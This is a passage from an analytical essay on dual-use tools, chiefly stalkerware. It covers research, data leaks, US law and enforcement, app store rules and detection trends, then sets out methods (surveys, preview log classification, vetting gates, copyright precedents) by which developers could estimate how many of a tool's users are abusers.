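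Sellers present most of these apps as tools for parents, employers or people worried about theft. mSpy, one of the largest, calls itself the best phone tracker "for parental control" on a German site, according to heise online's *mSpy*. Malwarebytes' *Catwatchful “child monitoring” app exposes victims’ data* reports that Catwatchful's maker also offered it for monitoring children and promised that it was "invisible and cannot be detected". Spyic's makers were more open about spying on partners, and PortSwigger quotes their assurance that "your spouse will never know that they are being monitored".

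Apps for watching children often overlap with apps for spying on a partner. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) summarises work by Molnar and Harkin, who analysed how spyware companies advertise and found several apps promoted for both purposes.

Some of the advertised uses are real, such as a parent checking where a nine-year-old is or a delivery company locating its vans. But the benefit *b* that a hidden app adds for honest buyers is very small, because Apple and Google build free parental controls into their phones and employers can buy management software for company phones.

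### Research on the apps and the people who use them

The first large study was *The Spyware Used in Intimate Partner Violence*, by Chatterjee and colleagues (2018). They searched the web and the app stores as an abuser would, with phrases about tracking a partner, and used machine learning to sort the results. They found several hundred apps that someone could use to spy on a partner. Dozens were openly spyware, but most were *dual-use* apps, which have a legitimate purpose such as finding a lost phone. They also found that some developers of dual-use apps used advertisements, blogs and customer support to encourage spying on partners. None of the antivirus products they tested treated dual-use apps as a threat.

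Their survey counted apps rather than users, so a phone finder with ten million ordinary users counts the same as a spyware product with a thousand customers. A larger survey by Almansoori, Gallardo and colleagues, *A Global Survey of Android Dual-Use Applications Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance* (2022), has the same limit. It searched Google's Play Store in 15 languages and 27 countries and collected more than 51,000 apps. Later papers disagree about how many of these were dual-use. *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025) gives 854, while *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* gives 3,988. The two figures may come from different stages of the filtering, but the nearly fivefold gap shows how unsettled the category is.

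Tseng, Bellini and colleagues (2020), in *The Tools and Tactics Used in Intimate Partner Surveillance*, studied the people instead. They copied more than 200,000 posts from five public English-language forums that they had found partly through searches such as "spyware track wife". Three of the forums were for people who suspected a partner of cheating. The researchers read 250 randomly chosen threads from each of these and marked the ones about monitoring a partner:

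| Forum | Threads | Share about monitoring a partner | Implied number of such threads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on investigative equipment | 268 | 78% | about 210 |
| B, on detecting infidelity | 1,175 | 51% | about 600 |
| C, a Reddit community on infidelity | 11,291 | 18% | about 2,000 |

The forum with the lowest share held about 70 percent of the threads on monitoring. Someone who judged these communities by their user mix would target Forum A and miss most of the activity. In about a third of the relevant threads on each forum, the replies moved the conversation further towards surveillance, which Tseng and colleagues call escalation. Some of these people had arrived with only a suspicion and learned a method of surveillance there.

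The other two forums consisted almost entirely of advertising. On one, a single account had written 45 percent of the posts, nearly all of them the same advertisement for a spyware product. A second account, whose name closely resembled the product's, posted short replies such as "Hello". Tseng and colleagues concluded that the company behind the product was trying to raise its position in search results. Those forums came up in the same searches about tracking a wife, so the company was competing for the customers sellers say they don't want.

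Surveys suggest that the behaviour is common. For its 2023 report, Kaspersky commissioned interviews with 21,000 people in 21 countries who were or had been in a relationship, and 12 percent admitted installing stalkerware or changing settings on a partner's phone. In a 2020 survey by NortonLifeLock, another security company, 10 percent of respondents admitted using an app to monitor a current or former partner. Kaspersky's question is broad, since switching on location sharing counts as changing a setting. Both percentages are shares of the population, so estimating the user mix would also require knowing how many people use the same apps to watch their children.

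### What leaked customer records show

Hackers or careless engineers have exposed the data of at least 26 stalkerware operations since 2017, by Whittaker's count. Some of the best-known leaks are these:

| Service and year | What got out | What it can show about purpose |
|---|---|---|
| mSpy, 2018 | Millions of records, including customer transactions and messages from monitored phones | A good deal, for anyone prepared to read victims' messages |
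| mSpy, 2024 | Support tickets going back to 2014, with 2.4 million email addresses | Whom the customer wanted to monitor, if the ticket mentions it |
| Cocospy, Spyic and Spyzie, 2025 | Over 3 million customer addresses, and data from monitored phones | Nothing from the addresses alone |
| Catwatchful, 2025 | 62,000 customer accounts and data from 26,000 phones | Nothing from the accounts alone |
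| Struktura's products, 2026 | 536,000 payment records | Which product someone bought, but not for whose phone |

The mSpy tickets are the most informative, because customers explain what they want. *mSpy (2024) Data Breach*, from the breach-notification site Have I Been Pwned, describes them as mostly requests for help installing the software on "target devices". According to Slashdot's *Data Breach Exposes Millions of mSpy Spyware Customers*, TechCrunch journalists read some and found people who wanted to secretly track partners, relatives or children. The people who wrote in included senior members of the US military and a serving federal appeals court judge. An Arkansas sheriff's office had asked for a free licence to try the app.

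These examples show that mSpy's staff knew customers were using the product to monitor their partners. A company that has answered messages about wives and boyfriends for ten years can't plausibly believe that it sells only to parents. We can't tell from the examples what percentage of the tickets were about partners, though, and nobody seems to have published a count of the tickets by target.

Such a count would be possible, but it would give a wide range. Suppose a researcher read a random sample of 400 tickets and found that 40 percent mentioned a partner, 25 percent mentioned a child and 35 percent mentioned nobody. The sampling error would be about five percentage points, but the tickets that mentioned nobody would add much more uncertainty. The partner share would be 40 percent if all of them came from parents and 75 percent if all came from people spying on partners. The higher figure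 is easier to believe, because a jealous husband has more reason than a parent to hide his purpose.

The tickets also probably overrepresent customers who monitor other adults. They cover only people who contacted support, and someone trying to install an app on another adult's locked phone is more likely to need help than a parent who bought the child's phone and knows the passcode. The 2.4 million addresses will include people who asked a question and never paid.

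The Cocospy leak is larger but shows less about why customers used the software. TechCrunch reported in early 2025 that a flaw shared by Cocospy and its sibling Spyic had exposed the email addresses of about 1.8 million and 880,000 customers, respectively. A similar flaw exposed about half a million more at Spyzie. Website Planet notes that the Cocospy and Spyic breach also revealed information about the people being watched. An email address doesn't show whether a customer was monitoring a child or a partner. The contents of the monitored phones would, but a researcher would have to read the victims' private messages.

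Catwatchful's figures show that the number of customers can differ from the number of victims. If each phone belonged to one account, at least 36,000 of the 62,000 accounts, or 58 percent, had no phone attached. Those account holders may have given up, failed to get hold of the phone they wanted to monitor, or removed the app before the leak.

The 536,000 records leaked in 2026 came from the website of Struktura, a Ukrainian company. TechRadar's *Huge stalkerware data breach sees 500,000 records leaked by hacktivists* reports that they contain names, email addresses, purchases and partial card details, but no payment dates. Calling them 536,000 "stalkerware customers" is an overstatement, because each record is a transaction, so someone who renewed a subscription five times may appear five times, and because some of the products don't monitor phones. TechNadu's *Stalkerware Data Breach* lists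 uMobix and Xnspy, which do, but also Geofinder, which is sold for locating a phone, and Peekviewer, which is sold for viewing private Instagram accounts.

### Hiding from the phone's owner

The share of benign users, *p*, is still unknown after years of leaks. A developer can still distinguish benign from abusive purposes by asking whether the app is hidden from the person who carries the phone.

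| Buyer | Would an app with a visible icon and a permanent notice do? |
|---|---|
| Parent of a young child | Yes |
| Employer who tracks company phones | Yes |
| Owner who fears theft | Mostly; a thief would see it, but the owner already knows |
| Parent who secretly reads a teenager's messages | No |
| Person who secretly monitors a partner | No |
| Person who forces a partner to accept monitoring | Yes |

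*Security and Privacy Product Inclusion* (2024), by Google engineers, describes consent as the critical difference between stalkerware and legitimate monitoring. Consent is what matters morally, but software can't observe it. Concealment is easier to check because the developer decides whether the app hides, and a regulator can install a copy to see whether it does.

The test is well targeted, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose that of 1,000 buyers, 300 are parents and employers who are content with a visible app, 100 are parents who want to watch a teenager secretly, 500 spy on a partner secretly, and 100 force a partner to accept monitoring. A ban on hiding the app stops 500 of the 600 partner abusers (83 percent) and 100 of the 400 others (25 percent), for a Targetedness Ratio of 3.3. If secretly reading a teenager's messages also counts as abuse, the ban stops 600 of 700 abusers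 and none of the other 300 buyers.

So the case against the test depends mainly on those 100 parents. Some have serious reasons, such as suspecting that an adult is grooming their child, and a visible app would warn the child and perhaps the adult. But they want the same hidden app as the 500, and no seller has found a way to supply only the parents.

The more troubling gap is that notifications do nothing for people who are coerced into being monitored. Google's researchers learned from domestic abuse support groups that victims often know the software is there and leave it in place because they fear what the abuser will do. Some abusers announce it as part of the abuse. In Kaspersky's survey, 10 percent of respondents had felt pressured by a partner to install a monitoring app. For other victims, a notification could be dangerous if it prompts them to delete the app before they have a safety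 plan. Kaspersky now warns users that removing the app will probably alert whoever installed it and may destroy evidence.

### The American test for interception devices

American law has had a version of the concealment test since 1968. Section 2512 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to make, sell or advertise a device while knowing, or having reason to know, that its design makes it "primarily useful for the purpose of the surreptitious interception" of communications. The maximum sentence is five years. A separate clause prohibits advertising a device of any design if the advertisement promotes secret interception.

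Like some other legal tests of a tool's main use, this one depends on the product's design. A prosecutor has to show that the design suits secret interception better than anything else, but not that most customers were spying on partners. A seller's claim to serve parents isn't a full answer, because a parent could use an app that was visible to the child. The advertising clause would also cover a company that sold an ordinary app by promising that a spouse would never know.

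The statute has gaps. Courts have generally read "interception" to mean capturing a message in transit, so the statute applies less clearly to an app that copies stored photos, and its definition of electronic communications excludes signals from tracking devices. Many sellers are also abroad, including the Ukrainian companies behind mSpy and the Struktura products.

Prosecutions of sellers have been rare. In 2014 Hammad Akbar, who ran a company that sold an app called StealthGenie, pleaded guilty in the first American conviction for advertising and selling phone spyware, and paid a $500,000 fine. The next comparable case came more than eleven years later, in January 2026, when Bryan Fleming, the founder of pcTattletale, pleaded guilty to federal charges that included selling and advertising surveillance software for unlawful uses. *Stalkerware Vendor's Guilty Plea* (Lee, 2026) calls it a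 rare victory. Two convictions in that time can't have deterred many sellers. In most other countries, according to Kaspersky, the law punishes the person who installs the app but not its developer.

### The SpyFone order

The Federal Trade Commission has instead used consumer protection law, which doesn't require proof of a crime. Its first stalkerware case, in 2019, was against Retina-X, which made three monitoring apps. The settlement let the company keep selling such apps, but it required buyers to state in writing that they would monitor only their child, an employee or an adult who had agreed in writing. The app also had to show an icon with its name. Only a parent could remove the icon, and only from their child's phone.

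In September 2021 the commission went further with SpyFone. It alleged that the company, Support King, secretly harvested people's movements, phone use and online activity, sold access to the data, including to stalkers, and protected it so badly that a hacker took the personal information of about 2,200 people. The order banned Support King and its chief executive, Scott Zuckerman, from the surveillance business. It also required the company to delete the data it had collected illegally and notify the owners of phones on which its app had been installed. In December 2025 the commission refused Zuckerman's request to lift the ban.

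The Retina-X order required a visible icon and a written promise. The icon was the effective safeguard, and the promise is no better than the tick boxes that voice-cloning services use. The SpyFone order amounts to withdrawal. It applies to the person as well as the product, which matters because an operator in this business can reopen under a new name.

In a 2023 agreement with the New York attorney general, Patrick Hinchy and 16 of his companies, which sold monitoring apps, agreed to pay $410,000 and to change the apps so that they told a phone's owner about the monitoring. Apps changed in this way still work for parents who monitor their children openly, but not for customers who want to monitor someone secretly.

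### The app stores' rules

Google stopped accepting advertisements for stalkerware in 2020 and bans such apps from its Play Store. It exempts apps for parents and businesses, but they must show a permanent notification and an identifying icon, and their makers may not present them as tools for secret surveillance. The rules also forbid apps for tracking a spouse, even if the spouse knows and agrees. This protects people coerced into agreeing, which a ban on concealed tracking alone would not do. It also restricts couples who really do agree, though they can still share their locations through an ordinary map app. Google's Play Protect, which scans Android phones, warns people about stalkerware and switches it off.

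Android lets people install apps from outside the store, so these rules don't apply to apps sold on the seller's own website. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* compared 20 parental control apps from the Play Store with 20 from elsewhere. The outside apps hid themselves on the phone and had fewer features designed for parents. Eight of them showed technical signs associated with stalkerware, and half had no privacy policy. Parents who want a visible app can find one in the store, so people who look elsewhere are more likely to want one that hides.

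The store's rules pushed hidden apps out of the store but didn't close the market for them. A person who wants one must now find a website, change a security setting and ignore warnings. Those steps may stop an abuser acting on impulse, but not a determined one.

### Whether infections fell

Kaspersky publishes the longest series of figures. It counts the users of its own phone security apps on whose phones it detected stalkerware:

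| Year | Affected users |
|---|---|
| 2018 | 40,386 |
| 2019 | 67,500 |
| 2020 | 53,870 |
| 2021 | about 32,700 |
| 2022 | 29,312 |
| 2023 | 31,031 |
| 2024 and 2025 together | more than 34,000 |

The count halved between 2019 and 2021 and then stayed level for two years. The last row looks like another halving, but Kaspersky's *Half of adults have experienced tech-enabled abuse, but most don't recognize it* (2026) may not cover the whole period. Digital Terminal's *India Records Highest Tech-Enabled Abuse Burden in APAC, Says Kaspersky* gives 2,148 affected devices in India in 2024 and 264 in "early 2025". India's 2023 figure was 2,492, so the only full-year comparison available shows a 14 percent fall.

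The timing of the larger fall suits the view that restrictions worked. Google's ban on ads came in 2020, and the SpyFone order came the year after. But the series depends on how many people use Kaspersky's products, and the company doesn't publish the number of phones behind these figures. A breakdown by country gives reason to doubt that view. The 2019 numbers below are calculated from the percentages in Kaspersky's *The State of Stalkerware in 2019* (2020):

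| Country | 2019 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | about 15,800 | 9,890 | −37% |
| Brazil | about 6,300 | 4,186 | −34% |
| India | about 6,100 | 2,492 | −59% |
| Germany | about 2,100 | 577 | −72% |
| United States | about 3,800 | 799 | −79% |

Detections fell most steeply in the United States and Germany. American regulators acted against stalkerware sellers in these years, but both governments also discouraged the use of Kaspersky's software. The United States had barred it from federal computers in 2017, and Germany's cybersecurity agency advised the public in March 2022 to replace it. With fewer customers, Kaspersky would detect less stalkerware even if its use had not declined. The smaller falls in Russia and Brazil are better evidence of a real decline, though they could also reflect changes in who uses the product.

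The count itself is as doubtful as its trend. In Kaspersky's survey, 7 percent of respondents reported that somebody had secretly installed stalkerware on one of their devices, which would mean many millions of people in the countries surveyed, though some may have reported software that was never there. The count could also miss cases, because most phones have no security app and an abuser who can install stalkerware can also remove one. Detection is imperfect too. The Coalition Against Stalkerware, an alliance of companies and victims' organisations, described the results of a 2025 test by the Electronic Frontier Foundation and AV-Comparatives as "still a mixed bag".

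Unlike Kaspersky's detection counts, the surveys don't depend on the company's market share. In 2021, 14 percent of respondents reported that a partner had installed an app or changed settings on their phone, and 13 percent did in interviews conducted in January 2024. This agrees with the flat detections in those years. No comparable survey covers the steep fall in detections before 2021.

Sales figures would be stronger evidence, but the leaks don't include them. KrebsOnSecurity (2018) reported mSpy's claim of more than a million paying customers, which can't be compared with the 2.4 million addresses leaked in 2024 because those had accumulated over a decade. Individual sellers do close, but new ones replace them. pcTattletale shut down after a hacker broke into it in 2024, and Cocospy, Spyic and Spyzie went offline a few months after their leaks. Kaspersky found 33 previously unknown families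 of stalkerware in 2024 and 2025, and a recent product called Eyezy entered its top ten.

Even a real decline in stalkerware would not necessarily mean less surveillance. In *Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026), 175 professionals at German women's shelters and counselling services estimated what their clients had faced in the previous four weeks. About half of the women had experienced abuse involving technology. Most often the abuser had signed in to a woman's accounts, used her phone or linked her messaging app to his own computer. Stalkerware was reported far less often. The figures are estimates, and professionals with an interest in the subject may have been more likely to respond. Still, they suggest a low marginal fraction *m* for stalkerware among abusers who know a partner's passcode, since the passcode alone gives them most of what stalkerware offers.

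It is unclear whether those abusers had switched from stalkerware. Tseng and colleagues found forum members recommending access to a partner's accounts years earlier, when spyware was easier to buy, so many abusers may never have needed an app. Stalkerware is most useful to people who lose access to the phone or the passwords, such as a former husband after a separation, and they have more reason to pay for an app that stays hidden.

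## How a developer could estimate the user mix before release

Even after years of leaks, outsiders can't say what share of stalkerware buyers are benign, and a developer has no customers to study before release. But the developer seldom needs an exact share. The break-even rule sets a minimum benign share for a release to do more good than harm, so the developer only has to know whether the tool's share will be above or below that minimum. If the minimum is 96 percent, the developer needs to distinguish a share of 94 percent from one of 98, but not 30 from 60. Easily gathered evidence can be enough when the share is far from the minimum, and a trial with real users is worthwhile mainly when it is close.

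### The record of earlier tools

A developer can most easily estimate the user mix from measurements of who used an earlier, similar tool. A few such measurements exist. Fontana and colleagues identified 4.2 percent of the people who asked Grok for images on X as abusers. ElevenLabs' chief executive said 99 percent of uses were positive. In the Telegram bot's poll, 70 percent of respondents wanted to undress private individuals. A developer can't average these figures, because the first is a share of people, the second a share of uses, and the third a share of answers about targets.

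The record of earlier tools can give a rough estimate of the abusive share and show how soon abusers arrive, which in ElevenLabs' case was within days. It is a poor guide when the new tool differs in a feature that attracted or deterred people. Grok's figure of 4.2 percent, for example, dates from after X's restrictions, so an unrestricted image editor on another social network would probably attract a larger share of abusers.

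The record also overrepresents tools that cause trouble, because journalists and researchers study them and tools whose users behave well leave little evidence.

### Requests on forums and in search engines

A developer can also look for people who are already asking for the tool, by searching for phrases that honest users and abusers would type and reading what they post in the places where they gather. This can show that abusive demand exists, whom the abusers want to target and which features they lack. For example, reading the deepfake forums in early 2019 would have shown who wanted a tool like DeepNude.

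Forums are much worse at showing proportions. A *Harvard Business Review* article that analyzed posts on forums like Reddit and Quora named therapy and companionship as the top use of generative AI. The economist David Deming, who worked on OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT use, notes in his newsletter, forklightning, that the corresponding category made up 1.9 percent of messages in ChatGPT's logs.

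The forum posts may still have been genuine. Deming reports that messages about learning made up 10.2 percent of the total and numbered more than 260 million a day, so 1.9 percent is about 48 million messages a day, enough to produce many forum posts. People are more likely to write about a chatbot that consoled them after a divorce than one that corrected an email, although editing was more than five times as common in the logs.

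Public posts about a tool that attracts abuse could lead a developer to overestimate or underestimate the share of abusers. A teacher who narrates lessons in a cloned voice has no reason to post about it, and neither does a man who has cloned his manager's voice to make a fraudulent call. People may be franker with a search engine, but search figures count searches rather than people, and someone who types "undress app" could be a worried parent. Honest users also describe what they want in many different ways, so a comparison of honest and abusive searches depends heavily on which phrases the developer includes.

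### Counting the people who would benefit

Developers of contested tools usually name a group that would benefit. To test this claim, they can interview some of its members about what they use now, then estimate the group's size.

Survey answers depend on the question. Universal City Studios and Walt Disney Productions sued Sony in 1976 because buyers of its Betamax video recorder were copying their films and programmes. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Sony Corp. v. Universal City Studios, Inc* (1984), both sides surveyed owners in 1978 about how they used the machine. In the studios' survey, 75.4 percent used it half or most of the time for *time-shifting* (recording a programme to watch it once later). In Sony's survey, 96 percent had used it to record a programme they would otherwise have missed. The figures are compatible because the studios asked about owners' usual use,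 while Sony asked whether they had ever used it that way.

Sony also called as witnesses rights holders who welcomed taping. They included officials of the professional baseball, football, basketball and hockey leagues, and Fred Rogers, whose children's programme reached more than three million families a day. Justice Breyer (2005), in *Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer Studios Inc. v. Grokster, Ltd*, wrote that programmes of the kind these witnesses owned made up about 9 percent of all recordings, though a much higher percentage of video recorder owners had taped such a programme at least once. A developer who asks people whether they would ever use a tool honestly will likewise get an answer that overstates the share of honest use.

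Before release, the developer has to estimate the number of benign users by combining smaller estimates. If there are 2,000 dubbing studios, half of them need to clone an actor's voice instead of using a stock one, and 60 percent of those would buy the tool, there would be 600 benign users. In the worked example, where a release needs more than 25 benign users for each abuser, the release would be justified only if fewer than 24 abusers got access. If each studio gains as much as ten ordinary users, the limit rises to 240. Either way, the developer should sell directly to studios instead of opening a public website.

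Interviews are weak evidence of need because people can say yes without committing to anything. A signed contract, a deposit or a beneficiary's willingness to accept an identity check is better evidence. A count of benign users also misses needs that don't exist yet. Breyer gives the example of the video rental industry, which grew up around the video recorder but wasn't mentioned in the 1984 judgment on recorders. Such cases are a reason for caution about a low count, but they don't favour release by themselves, because misuses are also hard to foresee, as Anderljung and Hazell point out.

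### Questions about the design

A developer can answer three questions from the specification alone. Does the function need another person's data? Does it work without that person's knowledge? Would a benign user accept having to get that person's consent?

| Function | Needs another person's data | Works without their knowledge | Would benign users accept a consent step? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in a stock voice | No | Does not arise | Nobody has to consent |
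| Cloning a voice | No, users can clone their own | Yes | Most would; people who have lost their speech may be unable to |
| Making a likeness add-on | No, users can copy themselves | Yes | People copying themselves would; satirists would not |
| Undressing a photo | No, but the sites sell it that way | Yes | The few who use their own photos would |
| Hidden phone monitoring | Yes | Yes, by design | No, because a person who agrees doesn't need a hidden app |

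The answers show whether benign users or abusers are likely to predominate and where a condition could separate them, but they don't give a percentage. Developers should also ask the questions about each function, not the whole product. For example, Grok needed nobody else's data to answer questions, but its photo editor let users alter strangers' pictures.

A developer could study consent with an experiment, for example by dividing 2,000 visitors at random into two equal groups. One group must get the person in the photo or recording to confirm by phone, while the other must complete an equally tedious step unrelated to consent. If 540 people finish in the first group and 900 in the second, about 40 percent of those willing to take some trouble either couldn't get the other person's agreement or didn't want to ask for it.

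That 40 percent would only approximate the abusive share, because it would include satirists and someone restoring a dead parent's voice, and would miss abusers who confirmed with a second phone of their own. Still, a result of 2 percent would be reassuring, and 80 percent would be hard to explain by benign uses alone.

### Classifying a preview's logs

In close cases, the developer has to observe how people use the tool, which it can do by opening a limited preview, keeping logs and classifying a sample of them. These logs raise more serious privacy concerns than those of most software because they contain the faces and voices of people who never signed up.

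Anthropic built Clio to study how people use its chatbot, Claude, without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the steps:

1. A model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar answers together.
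3. A model reads samples from each group and writes a title and a summary.
4. Software discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes summaries that still contain private information.
5. The software arranges the remaining groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

The team tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics the team already knew. Clio assigned 94 percent to the right category, compared with 5 percent for guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, about a twentieth of a cent each.

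Clio generates its own categories, whereas OpenAI's study used a fixed list. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) had a model classify a large sample of messages. According to Deming, GPT-5 assigned each message to one of 24 topics, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and the team checked its labels against people's judgements of public conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* says the researchers did not read users' messages. A fixed list suits a developer who knows what abuse would look like, such as a request to undress someone. Clio's approach is better for finding unexpected uses, and Anthropic used it for that purpose in October 2024 after launching a model that could operate a computer.

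Neither system would measure a user mix without changes. Clio's ordinary version discards small groups of chats. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example cut-off. In a preview with 200 testers, every abusive request could fall into a discarded group. For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without these limits, and authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. Anthropic used this version to find a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, although no individual conversation broke the rules. A preview would need this version, so the developer would have to tell testers that they have less privacy than ordinary users.

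The published ChatGPT data also exclude some of the users a developer would most need to count. *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample of 1.8 million conversations that omits deleted chats, users who opted out of model training, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. Solveo's *How People Actually Use ChatGPT?* lists the same exclusions for the 2025 study. These exclusions make sense in a study of ordinary use, but they would distort a count of abusers. Suppose 40 of 1,000 accounts are abusive, the company bans 20 of them, and 10 of the remaining 20 delete all their chats. The sample then contains 10 abusers among 970 accounts, or about 1 percent instead of 4.

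The classifier makes mistakes too. If the developer knows how often it does, a simple formula corrects the count:

abusive share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a classifier detects 90 percent of abusive sessions and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones. If it flags 60 percent of all sessions, the abusive share is about 66 percent, and this estimate hardly changes if the false-alarm rate is 1 or 3 percent instead. If it flags 3 percent of sessions, the abusive share is about 1 percent, but it would be about 2 percent with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and zero with a rate of 3 percent. The method is therefore more reliable when abuse is common, although the developer has less need for it then.

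Real classifiers can do much worse than this one. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged only 31 percent of the conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. The classifiers also wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

The developer also has to choose what to sample. OpenAI's later data weight every message equally, while the 2025 study picked one message from each sampled conversation, and OpenAI notes that the reported shares differ somewhat as a result. For a user mix, the right unit is the person. In the first section's invented example, a sample of images would show 73 percent abuse even though 5 percent of users are abusers.

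The developer should classify everything each sampled person did. Someone who abuses the tool once in 20 sessions has a 14 percent chance of being caught if the developer checks three sessions, and a 95 percent chance if it checks 60. At Clio's price, checking 60 sessions for each of 1,000 people would cost about $30, though images would cost more than text. With 1,000 people, the margin of error around an abusive share of 3 percent is about one percentage point.

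### Who turns up for a preview

Even accurate preview logs give a poor estimate of the user mix if the people in the preview differ from those who would use the capability after release. This problem is called *selection bias*. It was severe in OpenAI's Voice Engine preview because the company admitted only developers it trusted.

Even a preview open to anyone who asks gives a biased sample, because early users differ from later ones. Chatterji and colleagues found that ChatGPT's first users were disproportionately male and that the gap later narrowed dramatically. People also change how they use a tool. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to more than 70 percent of the total in about a year, and Deming attributes more than two-thirds of the growth in such messages to existing users. In a one-month preview, a company mostly observes beginners, and an abuser may need longer than that to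 discover what the tool can do.

The estimate also depends on where a developer recruits testers. Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to compare two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-1M-Chat, with Claude.ai. Coding was common in all three, but WildChat had many requests for image-generation prompts, and LMSYS-1M-Chat had more conversations that tested the models' limits. A developer who recruited testers from LMSYS users would probably overestimate the demand for forbidden content.

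Weighting can correct part of the bias. Suppose a preview has 900 existing customers, of whom 1 percent are abusers, and 100 anonymous newcomers, of whom 20 percent are. The abusive share in the preview is 2.9 percent. If the developer expects 80 percent of the public to be anonymous newcomers, the forecast rises to about 16 percent. Because the newcomers' abuse rate is estimated from only 100 people, the true public share could plausibly be from 10 to 23 percent. Weighting can't help with a group that was missing from the preview.

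A better preview would draw testers at random from a public waiting list, so that abusers' share of the testers would be about the same as their share of the applicants. The developer can record and refuse requests to undress somebody, which measures the demand without harming anyone. It should count mainly each person's early requests, because people stop asking for what a tool refuses.

### One gate under two mixes

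Many developers hope to avoid the question by vetting their users. But a gate's success depends on who applies, so the developer still needs an estimate of the mix. Imagine a gate that admits 95 percent of benign applicants and 20 percent of abusers, and 100,000 people who apply:

| | 5% of applicants are abusers | 80% of applicants are abusers |
|---|---|---|
| Benign applicants | 95,000 | 20,000 |
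| Abusive applicants | 5,000 | 80,000 |
| Benign users admitted | 90,250 | 19,000 |
| Abusers admitted | 1,000 | 16,000 |
| Abusive share of those admitted | 1.1% | 45.7% |

The gate is equally accurate in both columns, so in each it divides the number of abusers per benign user by 4.75 (95 ÷ 20). If there is one abuser for every 19 benign applicants, the gate leaves one for every 90 benign users. If there are four abusers for every benign applicant, it leaves almost as many abusers as benign users.

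If a release needs at least 25 benign users for each abuser, abusers can make up no more than 4 percent of users without a gate. With this gate, they can make up about 16 percent of applicants. The developer then has to find out whether the share of abusers is above or below 16 percent, which is easier than finding out whether it is above or below 4 percent. If abusers made up 80 percent of applicants, ordinary vetting would not be enough, because a gate that admitted 95 percent of benign applicants would have to stop more than 99 percent of abusers.

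Abusers who try again make the gate less effective. If everyone it rejects can apply once more with the same chance of success, the abusive share of those admitted rises from 1.1 to 1.9 percent in the first case and from 46 to 59 percent in the second.

A developer who knows the gate's error rates can also use its rejection rate, 8.75 percent in the first case and 65 percent in the second, to roughly estimate the share of abusers among applicants. The share of abusers the gate admits, 20 percent in both cases, is hard to measure. The developer can hire people to pose as abusers, as Consumer Reports' testers in effect did with voice cloning, but they will try only the tricks they can think of.

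### The same question in copyright law

American courts have long dealt with products that people use both lawfully and unlawfully. In the Betamax case, the Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four. It borrowed a rule from patent law and held that a seller of copying equipment is not responsible for its buyers' infringement if the product is "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Court relied on the rights holders who welcomed taping. It also held that taping a program to watch later was *fair use*, a lawful kind of copying, even when the rights holder objected. It declined to say how much lawful use is enough.

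The Sony test is far more lenient than the break-even rule. If only 9 percent of uses were benign, a release would do more good than harm only if each abusive use did less than a tenth as much marginal harm as a benign use did good. Home taping could conceivably meet that condition, since the trial court found that the studios had not shown any likely harm from time-shifting, but fake nudes could not. A nudifier's developer who pointed to a few consenting customers might satisfy a test like Sony's and still do far more harm than good.

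The Court returned to the question in 2005, in a case against Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software. The entertainment companies' expert classed 75 percent of the available files as infringing and another 15 percent as probably infringing, which left about 10 percent in neither group. These were shares of the files available, and Grokster did not know which ones people copied. The software companies also objected that rights holders sometimes permit free copying, according to the Court's opinion as reproduced by MIT OpenCourseWare. It is similarly hard for an outsider to tell from a picture or a cloned voice whether anyone gave permission.

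Breyer, writing for three justices, thought 10 percent was enough because it was close to Sony's 9 percent and lawful file-sharing was likely to grow. He conceded that 10 percent "if fixed for all time" might be too little. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wanted more evidence of lawful use. Breyer objected that inventors would then have to guess how a court would judge their rough estimates, and that a wrong guess could cost them up to $30,000 for each work infringed. The Court instead held Grokster liable for encouraging infringement, for example by marketing its software to users of Napster, an earlier file-sharing service.

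Congress chose a stricter test for tools that break digital locks. Section 1201 of the *Copyright Law of the United States* prohibits selling such a tool if any one of these is true:

- Its maker "primarily designed or produced" it to get round the lock.
- It has only a limited commercially significant purpose or use apart from that.
- The seller knowingly markets it for getting round the lock.

Only the clause about commercial purpose or use requires something like an estimate of the use mix. The developer can answer the design and marketing questions before release, much like the "primarily useful" question in the American law on interception devices. If a similar law covered fake nudes, a site that promised to undress "any woman" would break it through its advertising alone, regardless of how many customers used photos of themselves.

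In March 2026, the Supreme Court made it harder to hold companies responsible for their customers' copyright infringement. Cox, an internet provider, had kept serving customers whom record companies repeatedly reported for illegal downloads, and the record companies had won $1 billion from it. The Court unanimously reversed the verdict. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a company is now liable for contributing to infringement only if it induced the infringement or provided a service "tailored to that infringement".

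Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* explains that a "tailored" service is one that is not capable of substantial lawful uses, which preserves Sony's test. Knowing that customers infringe is not enough to make a company liable, even if it knows which ones do. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed with the outcome but thought the majority had needlessly ruled out other grounds for liability, such as aiding and abetting.

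The ruling bears on estimation because a company might prefer not to know its user mix if that knowledge made it liable. Knowledge alone no longer creates liability under copyright law, though a separate doctrine still applies to companies that profit directly from infringement and fail to use their power to stop it. However, the interception statute covers sellers who have "reason to know" what a device's design makes it useful for, and the EU's ban on nudifiers covers results that a developer could reasonably have foreseen, so avoiding an estimate would not protect a developer under those laws.

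### What no method can estimate

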